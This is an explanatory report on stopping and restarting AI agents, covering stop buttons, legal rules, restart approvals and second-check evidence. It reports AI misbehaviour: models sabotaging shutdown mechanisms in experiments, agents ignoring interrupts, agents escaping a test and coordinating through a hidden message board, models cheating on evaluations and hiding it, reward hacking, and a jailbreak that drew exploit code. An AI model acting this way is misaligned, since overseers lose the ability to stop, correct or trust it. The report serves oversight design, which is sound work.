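| The chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips that customers already have |
| The electricity supply | The utility or data center | Effects outside the building, such as orders already placed |

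The company with the invoice agent usually controls the tool interfaces and, perhaps through a cloud provider, the program's server, so its stop button should work on both. A sensible sequence would be to block the agent's bank credentials, end the program and then cancel any scheduled tasks. Blocking the credentials first keeps a second copy of the program from using them to pay anyone. For payments already on their way, the operator needs the bank's emergency number.

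Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that whoever orders a halt first ask where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive effective measure is, who controls that measure, and how anyone will check that it worked. A broader stop does more collateral damage, so disconnecting a data center does more than disconnecting one chip. An operator facing a live fault has little time to answer these questions, so the company should answer them beforehand and build the answers into the stop button.

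Even a simple stop is difficult with many agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of the 30 agents they studied. With five of the 30, users who have sent a request can't easily intervene until the agent finishes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways that people's dealings with agents fail. One is that an agent carries on after the user tries to interrupt it, as Yue's did.

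The person present when an agent needs to be stopped may not have an account. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is home, and proposes that equipment an agent controls should have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone present can use. A single machine is easy to stop. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that at a local level, "You literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

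When many firms must act together to stop an agent, success may depend on their goodwill. The Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, and antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A company whose agent relies on several suppliers can reduce this dependence on goodwill by writing the suppliers' emergency duties into its contracts.

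### Checking who gave the order

Even when one person can stop an agent, the command has to come from someone entitled to give it. Perez describes a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed a display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. It had identified the owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

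The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the three, since deleted files may be gone for good and administrative privileges let a stranger take over. A stop command should therefore do nothing except stop the agent. If operators have a separate credential that can only stop the agent, someone who steals it can cause a delay but can't delete records or gain control. Ordinary software outside the model should check the credential, because a stranger could convince the model in conversation that they are the owner.

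Every check also blocks some genuine stops. Suppose the invoice agent's operators have to log in before pressing the button, and the login fails one time in ten. Together they now catch 75% of unsafe weeks instead of 83%, which costs an extra £75 a week on average. The faulty login also blocks a tenth of the honest false alarms, which saves £18 a week. If a malicious stop costs £2,000, like any other false stop, the login must prevent at least one about every 35 weeks to pay for itself.

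A stop button in a locked office will rarely attract many malicious presses, so the lock on the door may be enough protection. A button that works over the internet might attract far more, so it needs a proper login. The company can make that login quicker and more reliable, for example by giving operators a badge to tap. The log should record who pressed the button, so that the company can deal with misuse afterwards instead of putting everyone through a long identity check during an emergency.

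Railways have dealt with malicious stops for more than a century. The train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. British railways keep the alarms and fine people who misuse them. They have also made false alarms less disruptive. On modern trains, the alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where it is safest to stop.

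That arrangement fails if nobody answers. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but they saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen climbed out onto the track. A stop button for an agent should confirm at once that the command has arrived, then show what has stopped and what is still running. Otherwise, a frightened operator may start pulling cables at random.

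### Bringing the agent to a safe halt

Engineers of industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and stopping the machine in a controlled way first. The international standard for emergency stops requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that it override all the machine's other functions. Both ideas apply to agents. An agent that is moving a customer database could have thirty seconds to finish or reverse the current transfer, after which the program would end even if the transfer was incomplete. Without a time limit, a faulty agent could keep trying to finish indefinitely.

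A halted system can still be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes supplied the remaining force, but they depended on a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Anyone who cuts off part of an agent should first know what else depends on it. If the invoice agent also renews the company's insurance, someone has to take over that task when the agent stops.

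The agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models resisted more when that instruction was moved into the standing instructions, which rank above a user's messages. These were artificial tests, and Perez found only two cases of resistance among the 1,213 real incidents. One was a driverless Cruise taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022. Resistance calls for the same remedy as Yue's case, a stop that works without the model's cooperation.

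Another approach is to make the agent halt by default. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that chips could run only while they receive a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute. A company could do the same with its agent's credentials, letting them expire unless an operator's system keeps renewing them. The agent would lose its access even if the operators lost contact with it. But a network fault would also halt it, so this makes sense mainly where failing to stop the agent would do far more harm than stopping it needlessly.

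Delaying the agent's most harmful actions gives every earlier step more time. Perez proposes a waiting period for some actions, such as holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. If the invoice agent's payments to new accounts were held for two hours, an operator who took the eight minutes described above would still be in time to stop all of them. Suppliers would be paid slightly later, but the company could exempt urgent bills.

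*HERA* (2026) describes an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices in a laboratory, under several of these safeguards. The operator grants it autonomy with a set phrase and can interrupt its code or withdraw the grant at any time. If the agent detects any possible risk to the equipment, it stops, notifies the operator, and doesn't work autonomously again until the operator renews the grant. The same operator controls both the stop and the restart, which may be reasonable when one expert supervises one experiment.

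### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers bring them to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and education, so the rule probably wouldn't cover an agent that pays suppliers. An organisation using a high-risk system must also suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The Act doesn't define a safe state or say which employee may press the button, and no public authority has the power to press it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed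 postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so companies should check which date now applies.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated body behind it.

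Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. The law does little to help an operator who wants to act before an incident becomes serious.

The United States has no equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, was still in committee in mid-September. It would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force during the review. The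 bill would apply only to developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue, so most companies that merely use agents would still have to arrange their own way to stop them.

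## What a restart should require, and who signs for it

Suppose the invoice agent receives an email that seems to come from a builder the company has paid for years. The email gives a new bank account. The agent saves the account number in its notes and pays £4,000 into the account. An operator who knows the builder becomes suspicious and presses the stop button, and the builder confirms by phone that the email was forged.

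Somebody will soon want the agent restarted, because other suppliers are waiting for their money. Before the agent pays anyone, the company should make sure it stays off, save the evidence, find the cause, fix it and test the fix. The company should then decide how much of the agent's memory to keep, and return its permissions gradually. The approvers should see evidence of each step before they sign, though they needn't do the work themselves.

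### Keeping the agent off

A halt should last until somebody deliberately ends it. The EU's Machinery Regulation makes this a legal requirement for physical machines. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine "but only permit restarting", so starting it takes a separate act. A machine also must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns. The same person may release the stop and start the machine, so the rule guards against accidental restarts but does little about bad judgement.

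Agents can also restart by accident. Companies often set their servers to relaunch any program that crashes, so an agent may be running again seconds after an operator kills its process. Approvers should therefore see the result of a check, such as a failed attempt to log in to the bank with the agent's credentials, which is stronger evidence than a dashboard that shows the word "paused". OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US safety standard for people who repair machines, similarly doesn't accept a push button as a way to cut off power. It requires workers to lock a breaker, valve or similar device in the off position and verify that the machine is isolated before they start work.

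In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter, within a day of launching it because users had prompted it to write racist messages. Less than a week later, staff accidentally reactivated it on Twitter during testing. Tay posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then sent many users the same message telling them to slow down and rest, and Microsoft took it offline again. The test evidently had access to the public account, and a private test account would have kept these posts from the public.

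People repairing the damage also need to know that the agent won't start while they work. When a group services a machine under OSHA's rules, each worker puts a personal lock on it, often through a shared lockbox, and removes that lock when their own work is finished. If a worker goes home and leaves a lock on, the employer may remove it only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the worker has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and ensure they know about the removal before they resume work.

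A company could give the same kind of lock to the accountant correcting the ledger and the engineer copying the agent's memory. Removing a lock means only that the person has finished and is out of the way. The accountant may not know whether the agent is safe, so removing the lock shouldn't count as one of the approvals for a restart.

### Saving the evidence

Before the engineer deletes the false account number from the agent's notes, the company should copy the logs, the notes, the standing instructions, the list of pending payments and the exact version of the model and program. If the engineer deletes the number first, nobody may be able to find out how it got there or whether the agent changed other suppliers' details in the same week.

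The copies should be stored where the agent can't reach them because, as Perez points out, records that an agent can change or delete remain vulnerable even if someone later stops it. Approvers should see a list of what was saved and what is missing. A gap in the logs doesn't have to prevent a restart, but it limits how confident anyone can be about the cause.

The law requires little of this. Perez found one partial rule in force, in China's 2026 measures on human-like chatbots. They require a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to store the relevant records. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and telemetry (operating data).

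### Finding the cause

The operator of an American nuclear reactor must shut it down if it exceeds a safety limit, which is set on an important measurement to protect the barriers that hold in radioactivity. Under the federal rule, as published on eCFR, the operator must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for the corrective action to prevent a recurrence. The operator may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it.

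The record has to connect the repair to the cause, which is hard because the same incident can be explained in several ways. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details after acting on a forged email, investigators might blame the email and suggest a better filter. Removing the agent's permission to change bank details without asking anyone would also protect against forgeries that the filter misses. Approvers should see which explanations the investigators considered and how they ruled out the ones they rejected.

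Early explanations can be badly wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the first account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal. Reports published five weeks later, which Perez summarises, described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had set up. A repair based on the first account could have changed one agent's behaviour and left the message board in place.

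When nobody finds the cause, the company can retire the agent or limit its authority so that a repeat would do very little harm. It shouldn't treat a week of fruitless searching as evidence that there was nothing to find.

### Testing the fix

Testing is much more informative when investigators know what triggered the fault. In the earlier example, the odds that a halted agent was safe were about 2.2 to 1, and the company needed 9 to 1. Suppose a safe agent always passes a test run, and an unsafe one misbehaves in a fraction q of runs. After n clean runs, the odds of safety are:

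2.2 × 1/(1 − q)^n

If the fault appears in one run in twenty, the company needs 28 clean runs to reach odds of 9 to 1. If it appears in one run in a thousand, the company needs about 1,400. But if engineers can replay the forged email, and the faulty agent falls for it nine times out of ten, one clean replay raises the odds to 22 to 1.

The engineers should run the same test on the unrepaired agent, in a copy that can't reach real money. If the old version also passes, the test doesn't detect the fault, so the new version's pass isn't evidence that the repair worked. They should also run some ordinary invoices, because a fix can cause new errors. For example, an agent that now rejects every change of bank details may be safe from forgers but unable to pay suppliers who really have moved banks.

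This arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which may not be true. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably admitted it. Cheating is harder when tests look like ordinary work and records are kept outside the agent.

A successful test can also turn into a restart that nobody approved if someone leaves the agent running. Under OSHA's rules, workers who need to power up a machine to test it must clear the area, take off the locks, run the test, then cut the power and put the locks back on before continuing the work. A company should likewise withdraw any temporary credentials as soon as the agent's test ends.

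### Choosing between saved state and a clean start

Resuming exactly where the agent stopped makes sense when the problem was outside the agent. Restate gives the example of pausing a customer support agent while engineers maintain a database, then letting it continue. The agent's record was sound before the pause and remains sound.

If the fault is in the record, the company can restore a copy from before the fault appeared. Developers also roll back models. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back a training run that February after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. Rolling back only works if someone knows when the fault began, and it discards good records along with bad ones. If the forged email arrived on Monday, Sunday's copy of the invoice agent's memory will lack both the false account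 and Monday's genuine payments. Somebody has to add those payments from the bank's records, or the agent may make them twice.

A clean start discards the most and is the safest choice if nobody can tell when the fault began. It requires wiping more than the agent's own memory. The OpenAI agents kept their message board in a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not modify. If someone had wiped every agent but not that store, the replacement agents could have read the old messages.

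Whoever approves a restart should see a list of everything that will survive it, including shared files, scheduled tasks and unfinished payments, with the name of the person who checked each item.

### Returning permissions in stages

A restart doesn't have to restore all of an agent's powers at once. Suppose that in its first week back, the invoice agent may pay only suppliers whose bank details an employee has confirmed, up to a total of £1,800. If this saves half of the £2,000 that a needless halt costs, the threshold becomes 1,000/(1,000 + 1,800), or 36%. An agent with a 31% chance of being unsafe would be far too risky to restart in full, but is just acceptable on these terms. Limiting what the agent can lose lets the company restart it sooner and with weaker evidence. The company should still save the old records first, since a running agent may overwrite them.

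The restricted period also provides evidence about whether the agent is safe. With the five operators from the earlier example, an unsafe agent goes a week without being stopped 17% of the time, and a safe one 90% of the time. A week without a stop therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 5.4, slightly more than one approver's signature does. This holds only if the fault could have appeared during that week. If the agent fails when a supplier changes banks, a week in which it isn't allowed to handle such changes provides no evidence about that fault.

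Aviation regulators returned the Boeing 737 MAX to service in this gradual way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and lifted the order in November 2020. Before returning a plane to service, an airline had to install new flight-control software, change some wiring, test the sensors, make a test flight and give its pilots simulator training. For newly built planes, the FAA issued the airworthiness certificates itself instead of delegating the job to Boeing. Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions, and the later ones could learn from the first flights. European regulators approved the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume commercial flights with it until January 2023.

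Approvers can agree to a whole restart schedule at once if it states what the agent may do at each stage, what evidence allows it to move up, and what halts it again. They should also check that somebody will be watching the agent. Under the EU's machinery rules, a remote supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine only when they can see its movements and working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. A similar rule for the invoice agent would prevent a restart over a weekend when the payment monitor is down.

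### Who gives permission

Established restart rules differ in who decides as well as in how many people must agree.

| What has stopped | Who can stop it | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with an emergency stop (EU) | Anyone who can reach the stop control | One operator, in two separate acts |
| A machine under group lockout (US) | Each worker who is servicing it | Nobody, until every worker's lock is off |
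| A reactor that has exceeded a safety limit (US) | The plant's operator, which must shut it down | The operator, once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it |
| A share under a regulatory halt (US) | The exchange where the share has its main listing | The same exchange, which clears trading to resume elsewhere |
| The Boeing 737 MAX (US) | The FAA | The FAA, then each airline, plane by plane |
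| Compound, a lending service on a blockchain | A "pause guardian", or a vote of token holders | Only a vote of token holders |
| Lido, a blockchain investment service | An emergency committee, for a fixed period | A vote of token holders, or nobody, because the pause expires |

The reactor rule moves the restart decision away from the people who lose money while the plant is idle, but only when the reactor has exceeded a safety limit. A company could make a similar distinction. If an operator pressed the wrong agent's button, a duty officer alone could confirm the mistake and restart the agent. If money went missing, two people should approve the restart, at least one of them from outside the team that runs the agent.

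When a share trades on many venues, its main exchange can both halt and restart trading. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, other venues may resume trading after a regulatory halt only once the main exchange has cleared the share. This prevents any venue from gaining an advantage by restarting early. A large company whose agent runs in several departments might likewise name one panel to approve the agent's restart in all of them.

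Exchanges also let a trading firm stop itself. A rule notice in the Federal Register (2019) describes a kill switch on an options exchange. A firm sends one message, and the exchange cancels the firm's orders and blocks new ones until re-entry is enabled. The block persists after the emergency, so the firm's trading program can't resume just because it is still sending orders. Nasdaq offers a version for share trading that acts automatically when a firm's trades exceed a limit the firm has set.

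Compound comes closest to having software enforce a rule that stopping is easy and restarting is hard. Its guardian is a small group that can pause functions such as new borrowing but can't unpause them, and can't prevent customers from withdrawing their money or repaying loans. Someone who stole the guardian's keys could cause disruption but couldn't restart anything. Token holders must vote to lift a pause, and the change takes effect only after a further delay.

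The same slow process can delay repairs. In September 2021 a faulty update to Compound gave some users tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens they weren't owed. The guardian could not pause the token distribution, and any fix had to go through about a week of voting and waiting. A company should therefore let its engineers repair and test a halted agent without the restart panel's permission, and require the panel's approval only before the agent can act on real accounts.

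The engineer who wrote the fix should present the evidence to the panel but shouldn't count as an approver, just as a clerk can't approve their own payment. The operator who stopped the agent should confirm that the explanation fits what they saw. Asking them is more important than giving them a vote. In the forged email case, they might mention that the agent had also paid an unfamiliar plumber that morning, which the investigators had missed.

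### What the approval record should contain

A signature is useful later only if investigators can tell what the person signed. Under a federal rule for American shipyards, reproduced by FindLaw, a coordinator approves each lock's application and removal and keeps a log that includes the equipment, the names of the people who applied and removed the lock, and the dates. For an agent, the log should also identify the program version, the saved state, the permissions granted and the evidence each approver saw. It should record refusals too, so that nobody can ask one approver after another until two agree.

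Software for running agents often makes resuming simpler than this. Restate can resume every paused run of a service with a single command. *Agent interrupts*, from the documentation for Genkit, a toolkit for building agents, shows an agent that pauses before a $50 transfer. The agent continues once the user's program sends back one response that marks the transfer as approved and includes an approver's email address. Genkit checks that the response matches the request that paused the agent. If the tool has to run again, its input must be the same as before, so no one can approve the $50 transfer and then change the amount.

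Those checks protect the request, but they don't establish that the email address belongs to the person who clicked or that a second person agreed. A company that wants two approvers has to add that requirement itself, in software the agent doesn't control, and make sure nobody can bypass it by typing the resume command directly.

A related problem is whether approvals given before a halt should still count afterwards. Restate describes an insurance agent that reads a claim, gets approval from three human reviewers and then calculates the payment. A bug in the currency conversion makes the calculation fail. An engineer fixes the bug and restarts the agent from that step, which preserves the three approvals so the reviewers don't have to repeat their work.

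Keeping the old approvals is reasonable if the reviewers decided only whether the claim was valid, because the bug affected nothing they had read. If they also approved an amount, and the corrected conversion changes it from £4,000 to £5,000, they should approve the new amount. If the bug was in the software that read the claim documents, none of the three approvals can be relied on, because the reviewers may have been reading errors. An old approval should remain valid only if everything the approver relied on is unchanged and still trustworthy. It should also expire after a fixed time, since a supplier who looked sound in March may be under investigation by May.

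None of these approvals is permission to restart the agent. The insurance reviewers agreed to pay one claim, and they may know nothing about the bug. Someone still has to decide whether an agent that converted currencies wrongly should handle claims at all.

### Why a second copy counts as a restart

An engineer tired of waiting for the panel could leave the halted invoice agent off and launch a copy under another name. The copy would have the same fault, and it would be paying the company's suppliers.

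Starting a copy of a halted agent takes little skill. As Perez notes, a program shut down on one server can be started again elsewhere. Restate has a command that begins a fresh run from an earlier run's prompt and returns a new identification number, so a rule that blocked only the old number wouldn't stop the new run. A colleague who hasn't heard about the halt may even bypass it by accident, by setting up the agent for another department.

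The rule should therefore cover anything that gives the halted agent's task, memory or credentials to a running program. The easiest way to enforce it is through credentials. If the company blocks the agent's access to the bank and requires two approvers to restore it, an unauthorised copy can run but can't pay anyone. Each agent needs its own credentials for this to work. If forty agents share one login, blocking it cuts off all forty, and somebody will soon be tempted to unblock it.

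Test copies that use dummy accounts shouldn't count as restarts, because engineers need them to test repairs. A replacement from another company is harder to classify. If the invoice agent failed because of a fault in its model, a product with a different model might be safe, but if it failed because nobody checks changes to bank details, the replacement will have the same weakness. Until the investigators know the cause, the replacement should need the same approvals as a restart. Approvers should also ask about copies already running, since a subsidiary's agent with the same instructions may be accepting forged emails too.

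### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic had to work out both a stop and a restart with no law designed for either. The two products involved, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

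According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a second product, so Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government's order is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it included conditions for lifting it. The order was an export control. A presidential order signed earlier that month had given AI security tasks to several senior officials, but Perez found that none of them was involved in this stop.

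The restart included many of the steps a planned procedure would require. Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon report, and the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

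The product with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because only a small, known group could use it. Operators can expand who may use a system in stages, just as they can expand what it may do.

It is harder to judge whether the repair justified the restart. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones from its competitors, and found that every one it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says the government's testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, the models were about as safe before the halt as after it, and the improved safeguards blocked more harmless programming requests. But Anthropic wanted its product back, and the government disclosed no specific security finding to compare with the company's account.

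Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The department that imposed the halt therefore also tested the repair and lifted the restrictions. The people who raised the concern can tell whether the repair fixes the problem, but nobody independent checked whether the halt was still needed.

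When Anthropic announced the return, it listed commitments to the government that included early access to future models, dedicated research teams and a large allocation of computing power. Some of these continued earlier work, and there is no public evidence that the government demanded them in exchange, but they go well beyond fixing one bypass. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". If nobody sets the conditions for a restart in advance, whoever controls it can ask for other things as well.

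Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four measures: how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. A shared scale would help governments and companies agree on when a bypass is serious enough for a halt, but they would still have to agree on who can end the halt.

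### What AI rules require before a restart

Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments covered national laws, international agreements, technical standards and the safety policies of leading developers. None of them states who may authorise a return to service or what evidence that person needs. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a safe state but doesn't specify what must happen before it restarts. The survey excluded laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as driving, so robotaxi operators may face restart rules that it didn't cover.

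One failed Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, included a restart rule. If a user twice expressed a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to go silent until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and decided what to do. The moderator, who would have worked for the chatbot's operator, would have been the only approver. One approver may be right for a decision that staff could face many times a day, while a person in distress is waiting. But as Perez points out, this arrangement leaves the decision inside the firm.

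Perez proposes letting governments order the companies that supply AI agents' computing and connections to halt the agents in an emergency. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. It would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and the affected companies could get a prompt review. If the June order had followed this model, Anthropic and its customers would have known from the first day what would end it.

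A legal order that expires protects companies from officials who impose a halt and then lose interest, just as Lido's expiring pause protects customers from a committee that might freeze their money indefinitely. But an unsafe agent could then restart because an official missed a deadline. Keeping the company's own halt in place until its approvers end it would prevent this. Inside a company, a deadline should force a decision. If the panel hasn't met within two days, the question should go to a more senior person, and the agent should stay off until that person answers.

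## Whether a second approver catches the first one's mistakes

In the earlier example, which used made-up figures, one approver wrongly approved an unsafe agent 20% of the time, and two independent approvers did so 4% of the time. Hospitals, airlines and banks have used second checks for decades, and researchers have measured how many honest mistakes some of these checks catch.

### How a second check fails

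Two approvers who rely on the same incomplete information can make the same mistake. If the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details and both approvers check a list that shows only suppliers' names, neither will notice the change.

Each approver may also take less care because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA on how people use automated aids, cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If restart approvers relaxed similarly and each wrongly approved 40% of unsafe agents instead of 20%, the two together would approve 16%. The second approver would then save the company about £102 per halt, compared with £778 if both stayed careful. If each wrongly approved 45%, the pair would do no better than one careful person.

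Whether the second person catches a mistake can also depend on what they know beforehand. In an independent check, they work out the answer from the original information before hearing the first person's answer. In a primed check, they hear that answer first. A nurse who asks a colleague "Is this 5 milligrams?" has primed the check, because the colleague now expects a 5 and may not notice that the prescription is for 0.5.

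Checks that rarely find anything also become routine. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The dose usually is still right, which makes it hard to stay alert for the day when somebody picks up the wrong bottle.

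### Nurses checking each other's work

In 2016, observers in a Sydney children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. For 3,563 of those doses, hospital policy required a second nurse to check the drug independently, without hearing its details from the first nurse beforehand. The nurses did this for only 36 doses (1%). For 92.5%, the first nurse gave the second details of the drug before the check, and for the rest the nurses skipped some or all of the check.

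A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check then looked for errors, and found 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates look alarming because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit, but it couldn't rule out a useful one.

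A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one for 416 of them. The doses that got a second check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the doses that one nurse checked alone. Independence can't explain the difference, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help, and nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so nurses may have asked at calmer moments, when they would have made fewer errors anyway.

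*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed thirteen studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Three of the studies were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, states the conclusion more strongly, as a finding that double-checking, as nurses do it, is not effective.

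The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, still supports second checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends the selective use of independent checks. This is compatible with the Sydney results, which provide almost no evidence about independent checks because nurses did so few of them.

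The best support for a second check comes from a randomised simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found the errors that the researchers had planted, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to check singly. A second check may therefore help a great deal and still miss most errors. In some pairs, the second nurse reassured a colleague who had been right to worry, so restart approvers should write down their doubts before they talk to each other.

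A double check can miss an error because staff skip the step that contains it, or because they check that step and approve it anyway. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found 29 errors that a double check could still have caught, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong. A checklist might have helped with the other 15, if staff followed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looking for hazards in a training exercise typically completed one of the seven items in the double check.

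*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, lists reasons nurses don't follow the rules, such as interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. In Sydney, each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study in which double-checking cut errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 drugs given. If both results held in one hospital, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of nursing time. That may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill, but it is hardly worthwhile for vitamins.

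### Two people watching the same screen

People who use an automated aid often accept its output without checking, which researchers call automation bias. They may then miss a problem that the aid did not flag (an omission error) or follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradict (a commission error). In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues asked whether a second person makes such errors less likely.

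In the experiment, which Skitka also described in the NASA report, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map while a computer aid prompted them to act. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events that needed a response and gave six false instructions.

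On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either number. If the two members of a pair had caught errors independently, the averages for pairs would have been about 0.6 and 1.8. With 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, the researchers would probably have noticed an improvement that large, though they could have missed a small one.

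The set-up may have been unfair to the pairs. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the flight. But restart approvers will usually have other work too. A companion study at NASA found that professional pilots also made these errors. It tested only two-person crews, so it couldn't show whether pairs made fewer errors than individuals.

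Telling the students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly reduce errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Students who were taught about automation bias obeyed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. Such training might make approvers on a restart panel slower to trust a dashboard that wrongly shows the fault as fixed. It probably wouldn't help them find a fault that the dashboard doesn't show.

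Taking the dashboard away would probably make things worse. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The students with the aid did worse only on the six events that it failed to announce, missing 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for the other students.

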